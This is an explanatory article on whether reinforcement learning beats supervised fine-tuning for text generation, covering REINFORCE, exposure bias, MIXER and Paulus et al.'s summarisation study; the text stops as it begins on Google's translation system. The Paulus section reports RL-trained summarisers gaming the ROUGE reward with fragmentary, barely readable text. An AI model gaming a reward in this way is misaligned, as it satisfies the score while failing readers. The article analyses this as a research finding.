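# Reinforcement learning versus supervised fine-tuning for text generation: does reward training go beyond imitating reference texts?

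## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each teach a text generator?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways of adjusting a language model after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict general text. In SFT, developers collect reference texts, such as human-written summaries, and train the model to give them high probability. In RL, the model generates texts, a scoring procedure assigns each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers applied both methods to summarisation and machine translation in the 2010s, and developers now apply them to chat assistants and to models that work on mathematics and programming problems.

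In theory, RL and SFT are more alike than RL's reputation suggests. Advocates of RL say it discovers ways of writing that no reference text contains and generalizes better to tasks outside the training data. Whether they are right depends on what each method changes in a model.

### Text as a chain of token choices

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and the text written so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a higher logit means a more probable token. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. RL researchers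 call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the text so far, and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters.

The probability of a whole text $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. If a three-token text has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the text's probability is their product, 0.18. So making a text more likely means making its tokens more likely, given the tokens before them. SFT and RL both change these next-token probabilities, although SFT is often described as working on tokens and RL as working on texts.

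### The SFT loss

SFT takes a reference text $y^*$ and minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of its token probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

For the three-token text above, the loss is 0.69 + 0.92 + 0.11, or about 1.71. It would reach zero only if the model gave every reference token probability 1. Pretraining uses the same loss, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Fine-tuning uses different data, and developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce responses rather than predict prompts.

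Every term in the sum depends on the correct prefix. When the model learns to predict the tenth token of a reference summary, it is given the first nine tokens of that summary, even if it would never have generated them itself. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the pre-chatbot literature, uses the standard term for this, teacher forcing. At generation time the model continues its own prefixes instead, and this mismatch with training is known as exposure bias.

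At each position, a small supervised fine-tuning step raises the reference token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the reference is "the council approved the budget" and the model gives "passed" the highest probability where the reference has "approved". The step then lowers the logit of "passed" the most, even though it is a good word, and barely changes the logit of a nonsensical token with almost no probability. The loss doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from an error, because its only evidence about quality is the reference writer's choice of words.

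### The RL objective and REINFORCE

RL maximises the expected reward over texts that the model itself generates:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right]$$

In reinforcement learning, the prompts come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the model generates the texts. The obstacle is that the reward has no usable derivative. A scoring procedure might return 0.8 for a finished summary, but this doesn't show how the score would change if the logit of the third token increased slightly.

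Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round this for neural networks with random outputs, decades before anyone trained a chatbot. The derivation rests on one identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution, the gradient of the expected reward becomes an average over samples, which a program can estimate by sampling:

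$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \big(r(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

If we ignore $b$, the method, which Williams named REINFORCE, is to sample a text, score it, find the direction in parameter space that would make the text more likely, and move the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the score. The scoring procedure can be anything that returns a number.

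Because $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, every token in the text receives the same multiplier. Williams also covered this case, in which an episode has several steps and a single reward at the end. If a summary has forty good words and one wrong date, the date gets the same multiplier as the good words, and training can isolate its effect only over many samples, some with the mistake and some without. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the first widely used chat models, reduces this problem by training a second network to estimate, at each token, how much reward is still to come, although the reward for quality still arrives only once, for the finished text.

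The $b$ in the formula is a baseline, a typical reward that the algorithm subtracts from the actual one. Subtracting it changes how noisy the updates are but not their average, because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to one and so the gradients of their logarithms average out to zero. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output, though the proof gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another. Lambert reports that a popular choice today is to sample several texts for the same prompt and compare each one's reward with the mean reward of the others, so that an update favors a text only if its reward is above that mean.

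Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the gradients of SFT and RL in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. Both contain $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes a text more likely. SFT applies it to a text from the dataset with a weight of one, whereas RL applies it to a text generated by the model, with a weight that the reward determines.

### Where the reward comes from

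Early work took its rewards from the metrics researchers already used to grade summaries and translations. ROUGE, the standard metric for summaries, counts how many of the reference's words or word sequences also appear in the generated text. Against the reference "the council approved the budget", the summary "the council passed the budget" matches four of five single words and two of four word pairs. BLEU, the standard metric for translation, instead measures what share of the generated text's word sequences, from one to four words long, appears in the reference, and it penalises output that is too short. As Shi and colleagues note, neither score is differentiable, so the SFT loss cannot target them directly, but REINFORCE can.

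A reward model replaces the overlap count with a learned score. People compare pairs of texts and pick the better one, and a neural network learns to give the preferred text a higher score. Usually, an S-shaped function converts the difference between two texts' scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers the first. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, that probability is about 60%. For problems with a checkable answer, a program can instead supply a verifiable reward, such as 1 if the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

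Whether RL can go beyond imitation depends largely on the source of the reward. A reference text scored by ROUGE against itself gets the maximum score, so RL on ROUGE can do no better than reproduce the reference. This is still imitation, though with a more forgiving measure of closeness than supervised fine-tuning uses. A reward model or a checker, however, can score a text higher than the reference.

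### Three possible summaries

In this example, a prompt has only three possible summaries, A, B and C, and each is a single choice with its own logit. The starting model, before training with either method, gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A is the reference, but a reward model scores it lowest, at 0.4, compared with 0.8 for B and 0.9 for C. The table shows the push that each method gives each logit, and the probabilities after one step that adds the push to the logit.

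| Summary | Probability | Reward | SFT push | Expected RL push | Probability after SFT step | Probability after RL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 0.70 | 0.4 | +0.30 | −0.0875 | 0.796 | 0.668 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | −0.25 | +0.069 | 0.164 | 0.279 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.05 | +0.019 | 0.040 | 0.053 |

The SFT column uses the rule given earlier, which is one minus the probability for the reference and the negative of the probability for every other summary. For RL, the mean reward is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.525. The expected push on each summary is its probability times its reward minus that mean, which for A is 0.70 × (0.4 − 0.525) = −0.0875.

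SFT moves the model towards A and lowers the average reward from 0.525 to 0.486. RL moves it away from A and raises the average to 0.538, so in this small sense RL does go beyond the reference. But C, the best summary, gains much less than B, because the model samples C only one time in twenty. With eight samples for the prompt, there is a two-in-three chance that C does not appear at all. When the model does sample C, C gets the strongest push that any summary gets from a single draw (+0.356, against +0.206 for B when the model samples B).

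The example also shows how a baseline makes training far less erratic without changing the average update. Most draws produce A. Without a baseline, each of them would raise A's logit by 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12, although A is the worst summary available, and only the less frequent draws of B and C would lower it. With the mean reward as the baseline, each draw of A lowers A's logit.

Jiang and colleagues also rewrite SFT as a special case of RL, which reproduces the SFT column exactly. The reward is zero for every text except the reference, whose reward is one divided by its current probability. If A is the reference, its reward is 1/0.70, or 1.43. The mean reward is then 1, and the expected push on A is 0.70 × 0.43 = +0.30. Dividing by the probability cancels the disadvantage that rare texts have in RL. If C were the reference, its reward would be 20 and the SFT push on it +0.95, about fifty times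 what RL gives it. Imitation is therefore much the faster way to teach C if somebody can already write it down. RL can help when nobody has written C down but a scoring procedure would give it a high score.

### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence offers a second way to state the contrast. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

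KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. Suppose the target $P$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, while the model $Q$ gives them 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. The forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q)$, is then 0.151, and the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \| P)$, is 0.050. Forward KL averages over the target, so it rises sharply when the model gives almost no probability to something the target contains. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, where C hardly ever appears, so the near-loss of C has little effect on it.

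Lambert derives both training methods from this formula. Minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising forward KL from the distribution of reference texts to the model, because the two differ only by a constant. If sixty annotators wrote A and forty wrote B, the model that minimises the loss writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, regardless of which is better.

For RL the derivation needs an extra ingredient, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which developers often add to keep training from drifting too far. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, maximising reward is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to the distribution

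$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{0}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which is the starting model $\pi_0$ reweighted in favour of high-reward texts. The textbook reading is that SFT spreads probability over everything in its target while RL can settle on one good kind of answer and neglect the rest. This holds as a tendency, with a qualification. Many recent systems for training reasoning drop the penalty altogether, and then there is no reweighted target left to approach. The objective alone would put all the probability on whichever text scores highest.

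### The claim in four parts

The statement that RL goes beyond imitation bundles together at least four others:

1. RL scores whole texts, where SFT adds up a loss over single reference tokens.
2. RL trains on the model's own outputs, where SFT trains on texts from elsewhere.
3. RL finds good outputs that are absent from the reference texts.
4. RL generalises better, so that what a model learns on one set of tasks transfers to others.

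RL by design scores whole texts and trains on the model's own outputs (on-policy training), so experiments are needed only to find out whether these features help. Discovery and generalisation are outcomes that a given training run may or may not produce. Lambert holds that RL from human feedback generalises far better across domains than SFT does. The three-summary example cannot test this claim because it has only one prompt.

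In the example, RL makes B and C more likely even though neither appears in the references. But the starting model could already write both. Showing that a text is absent from the references is much weaker than showing that the starting model wouldn't produce it, yet people often cite evidence for the first claim as support for the second.

Some methods share only some of these four features with RL. In rejection sampling, a developer draws many texts from the model, keeps those with the highest reward and trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. This uses whole-text scores and the model's own outputs, but no REINFORCE gradient. In on-policy distillation, the model writes the text and a stronger teacher model supplies a training signal at every token instead of a score for the whole text. If one of these methods matches RL on a task, the result is due to the features it shares with RL.

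Developers usually use both SFT and RL, and Jiang and colleagues observe that SFT usually comes first. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the template for ChatGPT, began with SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, followed by RL against a reward model. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, repeated the SFT-then-RL sequence. Its second SFT stage used about 800,000 samples, mostly generated by the model from the first RL stage. According to Lambert, several 2026 systems, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, train a number of specialist models with SFT and extensive RL, then merge them into one by on-policy distillation. Comparing a model before and after RL in such a pipeline therefore compares SFT alone with SFT plus RL, and the model trained with both has also had more training.

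## Why might imitating reference texts token by token fall short?

In the 2010s, researchers gave two reasons to expect problems with SFT. The first was exposure bias, which may cause a model to make mistakes once it continues its own prefixes. The second was that SFT computes its loss on single tokens, while evaluation scores the whole text. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used both reasons to argue for RL, but they have not held up equally well since.

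### How errors could compound

The mathematics of exposure bias comes from imitation learning, in which a learner, often a robot, copies an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. If a self-driving car learns from a good driver, its demonstrations cover only the middle of the road. Once the car drifts towards the verge, it has no examples to copy, so a second error becomes more likely.

Suppose a model picks a wrong token with probability $\epsilon$ whenever the prefix is correct. If errors had no effect on later tokens, a text of $T$ tokens would contain $T\epsilon$ wrong tokens on average. In the worst case, every token after the first error is wrong too. The first error falls on any given position with probability at most $\epsilon$ and makes at most $T$ tokens wrong, so summing over all $T$ positions bounds the expected number of wrong tokens by $T^2\epsilon$. Ross, Gordon and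 Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell and point out that errors do grow this fast in some problems. With an error rate of 0.1%, a text of 100 tokens would contain 0.1 wrong tokens on average without compounding and 4.9 in the worst case. Doubling the length to 200 tokens doubles the first figure to 0.2 but nearly quadruples the second to 18.8.

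A simpler and more widely repeated argument is that small errors compound. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 tokens contain no error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and for 500 tokens it is below 1%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that the calculation assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and a model that never corrects its mistakes. Under the same assumptions, they show that a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. The calculation therefore supports making models slightly more accurate as much as it supports abandoning imitation. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the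 independence assumption, because a transformer (the network design behind current language models) takes in everything it has written so far, and its error rate can fall as well as rise as it writes.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. The bound then becomes $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and errors grow only in proportion to length. If a mistake is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can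 consult the expert during training. For text, DAgger would also need somebody to supply the best next word for each of the model's half-written sentences, so researchers looked for methods that take less work.

### One reference among many good texts

The calculations above count wrong tokens, but in most writing it is unclear what a wrong token is. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) covers two tasks that differ in this respect. In image captioning, each picture came with five human captions, and many more would have been acceptable. In parsing, the model wrote out a sentence's grammatical structure, and nearly every sentence has just one correct answer. The captioning model had a perplexity of about 7, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely words at each step. The parsing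 model had a perplexity of 1.1. When a captioning model departs from its reference, it has usually chosen a different wording, which may be just as good.

A model trained with SFT learns the reference writers' mix of wordings, but not which wording makes the better text. A low loss also doesn't guarantee a high score on the evaluation metric. Ranzato and colleagues argued that a model evaluated on BLEU or ROUGE should be trained on that metric.

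### Two remedies from 2015

The two best-known early remedies, scheduled sampling and MIXER, were tested on recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time into a fixed-size memory. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks, and the networks in these experiments were tiny by present standards.

Scheduled sampling, introduced by Bengio and colleagues, keeps the SFT loss but changes the prefix. Before each prediction, the model receives either the previous reference token, as usual, or a token sampled from its own predictions, chosen at random. The probability of using the model's own token starts near zero, because an untrained model's tokens are close to random, and rises over the course of training. On captioning, this raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6. When the model was fed its own tokens from the start, training failed and BLEU was 11.2. A control that used random words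 instead of the model's own scored 29.2, so a small part of the gain came from noise of any kind.

Because the method takes the prefix from the model but the target from the reference, the target can be wrong for the prefix. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the reference "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk" so far, the next target is still the fifth word of the reference, so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

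MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) replaces the target with a score for the whole text. It begins with ordinary SFT, whose loss is also called cross-entropy. Next, the SFT loss covers all but the last two or three tokens of each text, which the model writes itself. The program scores the result with BLEU or ROUGE and applies REINFORCE to the tokens the model wrote. Each later stage leaves two or three more tokens to the model, until it writes the whole text and only REINFORCE remains. With three tokens per stage and a 15-word headline, SFT would cover the first 12 words, then the first 9, and so on.

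The slow handover from SFT to REINFORCE was necessary because a random model with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words almost never writes a sentence that earns any reward. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start. SFT narrows the choice at each step from 10,000 words to roughly 50.

They tested MIXER on writing headlines for news stories, translating subtitles of TED talks from German to English, and captioning images. In these results the model always takes its most probable next word:

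| Task | Metric | SFT | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER scores highest on all three tasks, but the middle column suggests that the reasons differ. Scheduled sampling addresses only exposure bias, and does so imperfectly. In translation it delivers about four fifths of MIXER's gain, so practice on the model's own prefixes seems to matter most there. In headline writing it lowers the score, and the gain appears only when training uses the test metric.

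Training on a metric can also improve a model's score on that metric and little else. The headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, well below the 8.16 of plain SFT, while the model trained on BLEU beat SFT on both metrics. A likely reason is that the version of ROUGE-2 used in this experiment does not penalise surplus words, whereas BLEU does. Paulus and colleagues soon applied a mixture of the two losses to longer summaries and faced the same question of how well a higher ROUGE score reflects quality.

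### How large is exposure bias in practice?

MIXER changes the prefixes and the objective together, so its scores don't measure exposure bias directly. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) isolated it by changing only the prefix. The researchers trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it either a real passage or one it had written, and let it continue for 20 tokens. If exposure bias is serious, the continuations of real text should be much better, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer.

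The gap was small and didn't widen as the prefix got longer. On automatic metrics, continuations scored about 1% higher after a real prefix than after the model's own. Human raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave continuations 3.74 after a real 20-token prefix and 3.72 after the model's own. With 60-token prefixes, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted the context differed by about 3%. He and colleagues then deliberately damaged the prefixes. Shuffling the words of a real passage lowered BLEU by 6 to 10%, but the model made up more of that loss the longer it wrote, which they call self-recovery. They acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix altogether would also pass this test.

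Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. They had it generate up to 512 tokens and, at each one, compared its predictions with those of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for an ideal writer. Accumulated error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. When the model always took its most probable token, total error was 61% higher than it would have been without compounding.

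The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. He and colleagues looked at prefixes of at most about 100 tokens, too short to show a slow build-up of errors. The 61% excess that Arora and colleagues found is also far below the worst case. At 500 tokens, the $T^2\epsilon$ bound allows 500 times the error of a model whose errors don't compound, and they measured 1.6 times. The excess fell to 39% when the same trained model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, so a good part of the problem came from how the software picked tokens. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because the stand-in model was itself trained by teacher forcing and may be unreliable on unusual prefixes.

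Exposure bias is clearer when a model works on unfamiliar material. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a German-English translator on medical texts and tested it on law, IT, the Koran and film subtitles. They compared SFT alone with SFT followed by minimum risk training, a method closely related to RL in which the model writes several translations of each sentence (here, four) and shifts probability towards those with higher BLEU. Bilingual annotators counted hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source.

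On medical text, the SFT model hallucinated in 1 to 2% of translations, and minimum risk training left BLEU essentially unchanged (58.9 before, 58.8 after). On the other domains, the SFT model hallucinated in 33% of translations, and minimum risk training reduced this to 26%. For example, the SFT model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", which resembles the wording of a package leaflet, while the model trained with minimum risk training produced "We have found it."

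Wang and Sennrich also looked at the probabilities behind such failures. On unfamiliar text, the SFT model gave the correct translation a higher probability than a random medical sentence only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally likely, so little steered the model back once it had started on the wrong sentence. Minimum risk training widened the difference. Because it also made BLEU the objective, the whole improvement can't be attributed to training the model on its own outputs. But if training on BLEU were the main cause, one would expect some gain on medical text as well, and there was none. Even after minimum risk training, about a quarter of the translations of unfamiliar sentences were still hallucinations.

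### When imitation need not suffer from length

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound starts from a fixed error rate per token. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, started instead from the loss that language models actually use. Minimising it brings the model's distribution over complete texts close to that of the reference writers. Their analysis follows that distance directly, and length drops out. If $n$ is the number of reference texts, $|\Pi|$ the number of different models that training could choose from, and the score runs from 0 to 1, then with probability $1-\delta$

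$$\text{shortfall in average score} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

With a million candidate models, 10,000 references and 95% confidence, the imitator's average score is at most 0.06 below that of the reference writers, whether the texts have 50 tokens or 5,000. The result extends to real networks, which have infinitely many possible settings, but this requires a more elaborate count. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as episodes grew longer. A simplified test on language generation showed broadly the same result, though less clearly.

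The guarantee requires a network that uses the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, and prompts that resemble those in training, which excludes Wang and Sennrich's legal and religious texts. Some setting of the network must also be able to reproduce the reference writers exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined what happens when no setting can, for instance when a small model copies a much stronger one. Minimising the SFT loss can then produce a model whose error, measured as squared distance from the target distribution, exceeds that of the best available model by a factor that grows in proportion to the text length $T$. Any other loss that adds up token by token has the same weakness, even if the learner practises on its own prefixes as in DAgger. Methods that compare whole texts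 can avoid it in principle, but the known ones take far too much computation.

Long texts alone are therefore not a reason to give up imitation, although weak models and unfamiliar prompts may be. The guarantee is also only for a score close to the reference writers' average. Better imitation does not remove that limit, which is why the mismatch argument has held up better than the one about compounding errors.

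### Recovery without a delete key

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RL doesn't obviously overcome exposure bias by teaching a language model to recover from its mistakes, unless the model can backtrack. A driver who drifts can steer back to the middle of the road, but a summariser that has written the wrong year can only append more tokens, and a summary that corrects itself halfway through is still a bad summary. In the terms of Ross and colleagues, $u$ is large. Practising on its own outputs can make the model less likely to write the wrong year, but can teach it little about how to recover afterwards.

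Mistakes can matter less in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. If only the final answer counts, a model that notices a slip in its reasoning can correct it with a few extra tokens. Researchers have begun to measure whether models notice their own mistakes.

Exposure bias also occurs across whole turns, in large models from 2025. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table assigning numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without a chain of thought, even the best of the first group they tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though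 they were scored only on whether the latest addition was right. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at that turn when the history was error-free, but less accurate when it contained errors.

Qwen3 models that had learned through RL to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers, and the software had removed the reasoning from previous turns. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, while telling them to check their work helped only partly. The result is therefore not strong evidence that RL teaches models to recover from mistakes, because the reasoning models seem to have ignored their earlier answers, and the experiment can't separate the influence of RL from that of the shortened history.

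An earlier mistake is harder for a model to ignore when it concerns the problem the model is trying to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20%, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. The effect persisted even when models received outside feedback or correctly judged that the earlier attempt had failed. For the worst-affected models, repeated rounds of self-correction could make the answers steadily worse. Extra fine-tuning and cleaning up the context each restored only part of the lost accuracy.

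## What did Paulus et al. show about summarisation?

MIXER raised ROUGE scores on headlines a few words long. Two years later, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), researchers at the software company Salesforce, applied RL to summaries of several sentences. Their paper, *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, reported the highest ROUGE-1 score yet for a system that writes its own sentences instead of extracting sentences from the source text. They posted it in May 2017 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2018, so later authors cite it under either year.

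MIT Technology Review's *An Algorithm Summarizes Lengthy Text Surprisingly Well* (2017) described a Salesforce system that experiments to produce its own summaries, using a method that had also taught computers to play complex games and control robots. The comparison with games is misleading in one respect, because a game-playing program can win with moves nobody has played before, while the Salesforce model was rewarded for how closely its summary resembled one a person had already written.

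The main dataset pairs news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail with short human-written summaries. It has 287,113 pairs for training and 11,490 for testing. After the researchers shortened the longest stories, the average story had 632 tokens and the average summary 53. The model was a recurrent network that could either choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the story. To reduce repetition, the researchers also let it look back over the words it had already written.

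Paulus et al. trained three versions of their summarisation model. One had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other two started from the finished SFT model and continued training, one with reinforcement learning (RL) alone and the other with RL and SFT at the same time.

### Self-critical training

For each story, the model writes two summaries. It samples one, $y^s$, according to its token probabilities, and writes the other, $\hat{y}$, greedily, by always taking the most probable token. The RL loss compares their rewards:

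$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^s_t \mid x, y^s_{<t})$$

This is REINFORCE with the greedy summary's reward as the baseline. If the greedy summary scores 0.36 and the sampled one 0.40, the factor in front is −0.04, and minimising the loss makes every token of the sampled summary more likely. If the sampled summary scores 0.30, the factor is +0.06 and its tokens become less likely.

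The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed. The score combines the fraction of the summary's words that are in this series with the fraction of the reference's words that are.

The method comes from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. It needs no second network to estimate a baseline, and it makes a sample more probable only if the sample scores higher than what the system would currently output. On captions it raised CIDEr, a metric that compares a caption with several human ones, from 90.9 after SFT to 106.3, slightly above MIXER's 104.9. BLEU and ROUGE-L rose too, although neither was the reward. Rennie and colleagues also tried a separate baseline for each word, which should have assigned credit more precisely,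 but it brought no significant further gain. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, later replaced the greedy baseline with a different one and got better results without extra computation.

Paulus and colleagues expected that RL on ROUGE alone might produce high-scoring but unnatural text. The SFT loss trains a model to predict plausible next words, so they added it back:

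$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{SFT}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The SFT term still matters when RL has 99.84% of the weight, partly because the two losses have different scales. In the example above, where the sample wins by 0.04, the RL term pushes on the sample's tokens with a strength of about 0.04 and the SFT term pushes on the reference's tokens with a strength of 0.0016, a ratio of 25 to 1. The RL pushes also partly cancel, because they make some samples more likely and others less likely. The SFT term always favours the reference, and its pull grows as RL moves the model away from what SFT taught it. It therefore acts much like the KL penalty in later systems, except that it pulls the model towards the references instead of the starting model.

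### Higher scores, worse summaries

The researchers had five people rate the summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance. The table shows those ratings alongside the ROUGE scores on the full test set. Its top row is a standard baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
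| First three sentences | 39.2 | 15.7 | 35.5 | – | – |
| SFT | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The paper's abstract gives the score of 41.16 and then says that people judged "our model" to produce better summaries, but those results come from two different models. People found the summaries from the model that scored 41.16 the least readable and least relevant. The model they preferred scored 39.87, only 0.67 above copying the first three sentences.

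The summaries of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix, show what went wrong. The RL summary opens with two statements copied almost word for word from the article, then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Next come "In" and "And" as one-word sentences. This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the SFT summary and 44.00 for the mixed one. Those two were also inaccurate. The SFT summary put Button in Azerbaijan, which the article mentions only as the site of a future race, and the mixed one called Button somebody's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain". ROUGE does not directly detect such errors.

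The fragments plausibly appear because they raise the score. If a summary of $G$ words shares $M$ words in order with a reference of $R$ words, its ROUGE-L is $2M/(G+R)$. Adding a word therefore raises the expected score if its chance of extending the match is more than half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, any word with a better than one-in-five chance does so, whether or not it completes a sentence, and common words such as "in" and "and" may well qualify. ROUGE-2 counts only adjacent pairs, so stray words add little to it. This fits the table, where pure RL leads the mixed model by more than two points on ROUGE-L but has no lead on ROUGE-2. Rewarding ROUGE-2 instead did not solve the problem, because the summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

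In the Salesforce AI Research blog post *Your TLDR by an ai* (2017), Paulus and colleagues wrote that their models with the highest ROUGE scores produced "barely-readable summaries", and they called for better metrics to train on.

The mixed model beat SFT by 0.28 points on readability and 0.31 on relevance. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar evaluation, also with 100 articles and five raters, and reports margins of error of 0.16 to 0.19 on each readability score. If Paulus et al.'s ratings were about as noisy, the mixed model's lead is only suggestive, but pure RL's 2.58-point loss on readability is far too large to be noise. An earlier version of the Paulus paper has different ratings but ranks the models in the same order (7.88 for SFT, 5.43 for RL and 8.15 for the mixture). Human-written summaries scored 9.85 in that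 version, well above all three models.

On a second dataset, from the New York Times, the mixed model kept nearly all of RL's gain in ROUGE-1. SFT scored 44.26, RL 47.22 and the mixed model 47.03. The researchers collected no human ratings on this dataset, so it's unknown whether readers would have noticed the differences.

### RL in Google's 2016 translation system

Google's translation researchers had already asked whether readers notice such gains. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), they trained a large recurrent network with SFT on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences, then added an RL stage, again mixed with the SFT loss.

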